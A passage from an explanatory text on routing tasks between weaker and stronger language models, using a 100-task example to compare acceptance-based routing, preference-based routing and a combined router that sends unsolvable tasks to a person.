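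Output that is better than acceptable can also be worth more. In the 100-task example, the acceptance router delivers the less preferred output on 35 of the 50 tasks that both models can do. If these tasks are advertisements, and a better advertisement sells more, calling the strong model for those 35 tasks may be worth far more than it costs. A preference alone does not show how much better the strong model's output is, so the developer also needs to estimate what the improvement is worth.

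Which output is better may matter even when both models fail. Wang and colleagues argue that users would want the more capable model to attempt a query that no model can solve, though they present this as a judgment that readers may reject. A failed attempt can still contain a useful idea or give a person a better draft to work from, but it helps much less if the user cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

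A router can use both signals by first predicting which models would produce an acceptable output and then choosing the model whose output people would prefer. If no model is likely to pass, the task goes to a person. With perfect predictions, this router would make 55 strong-model calls on the 100 tasks, 18 fewer than the preference router. It would deliver the preferred output on all 75 tasks that the models can do, and a person would handle the other 25.
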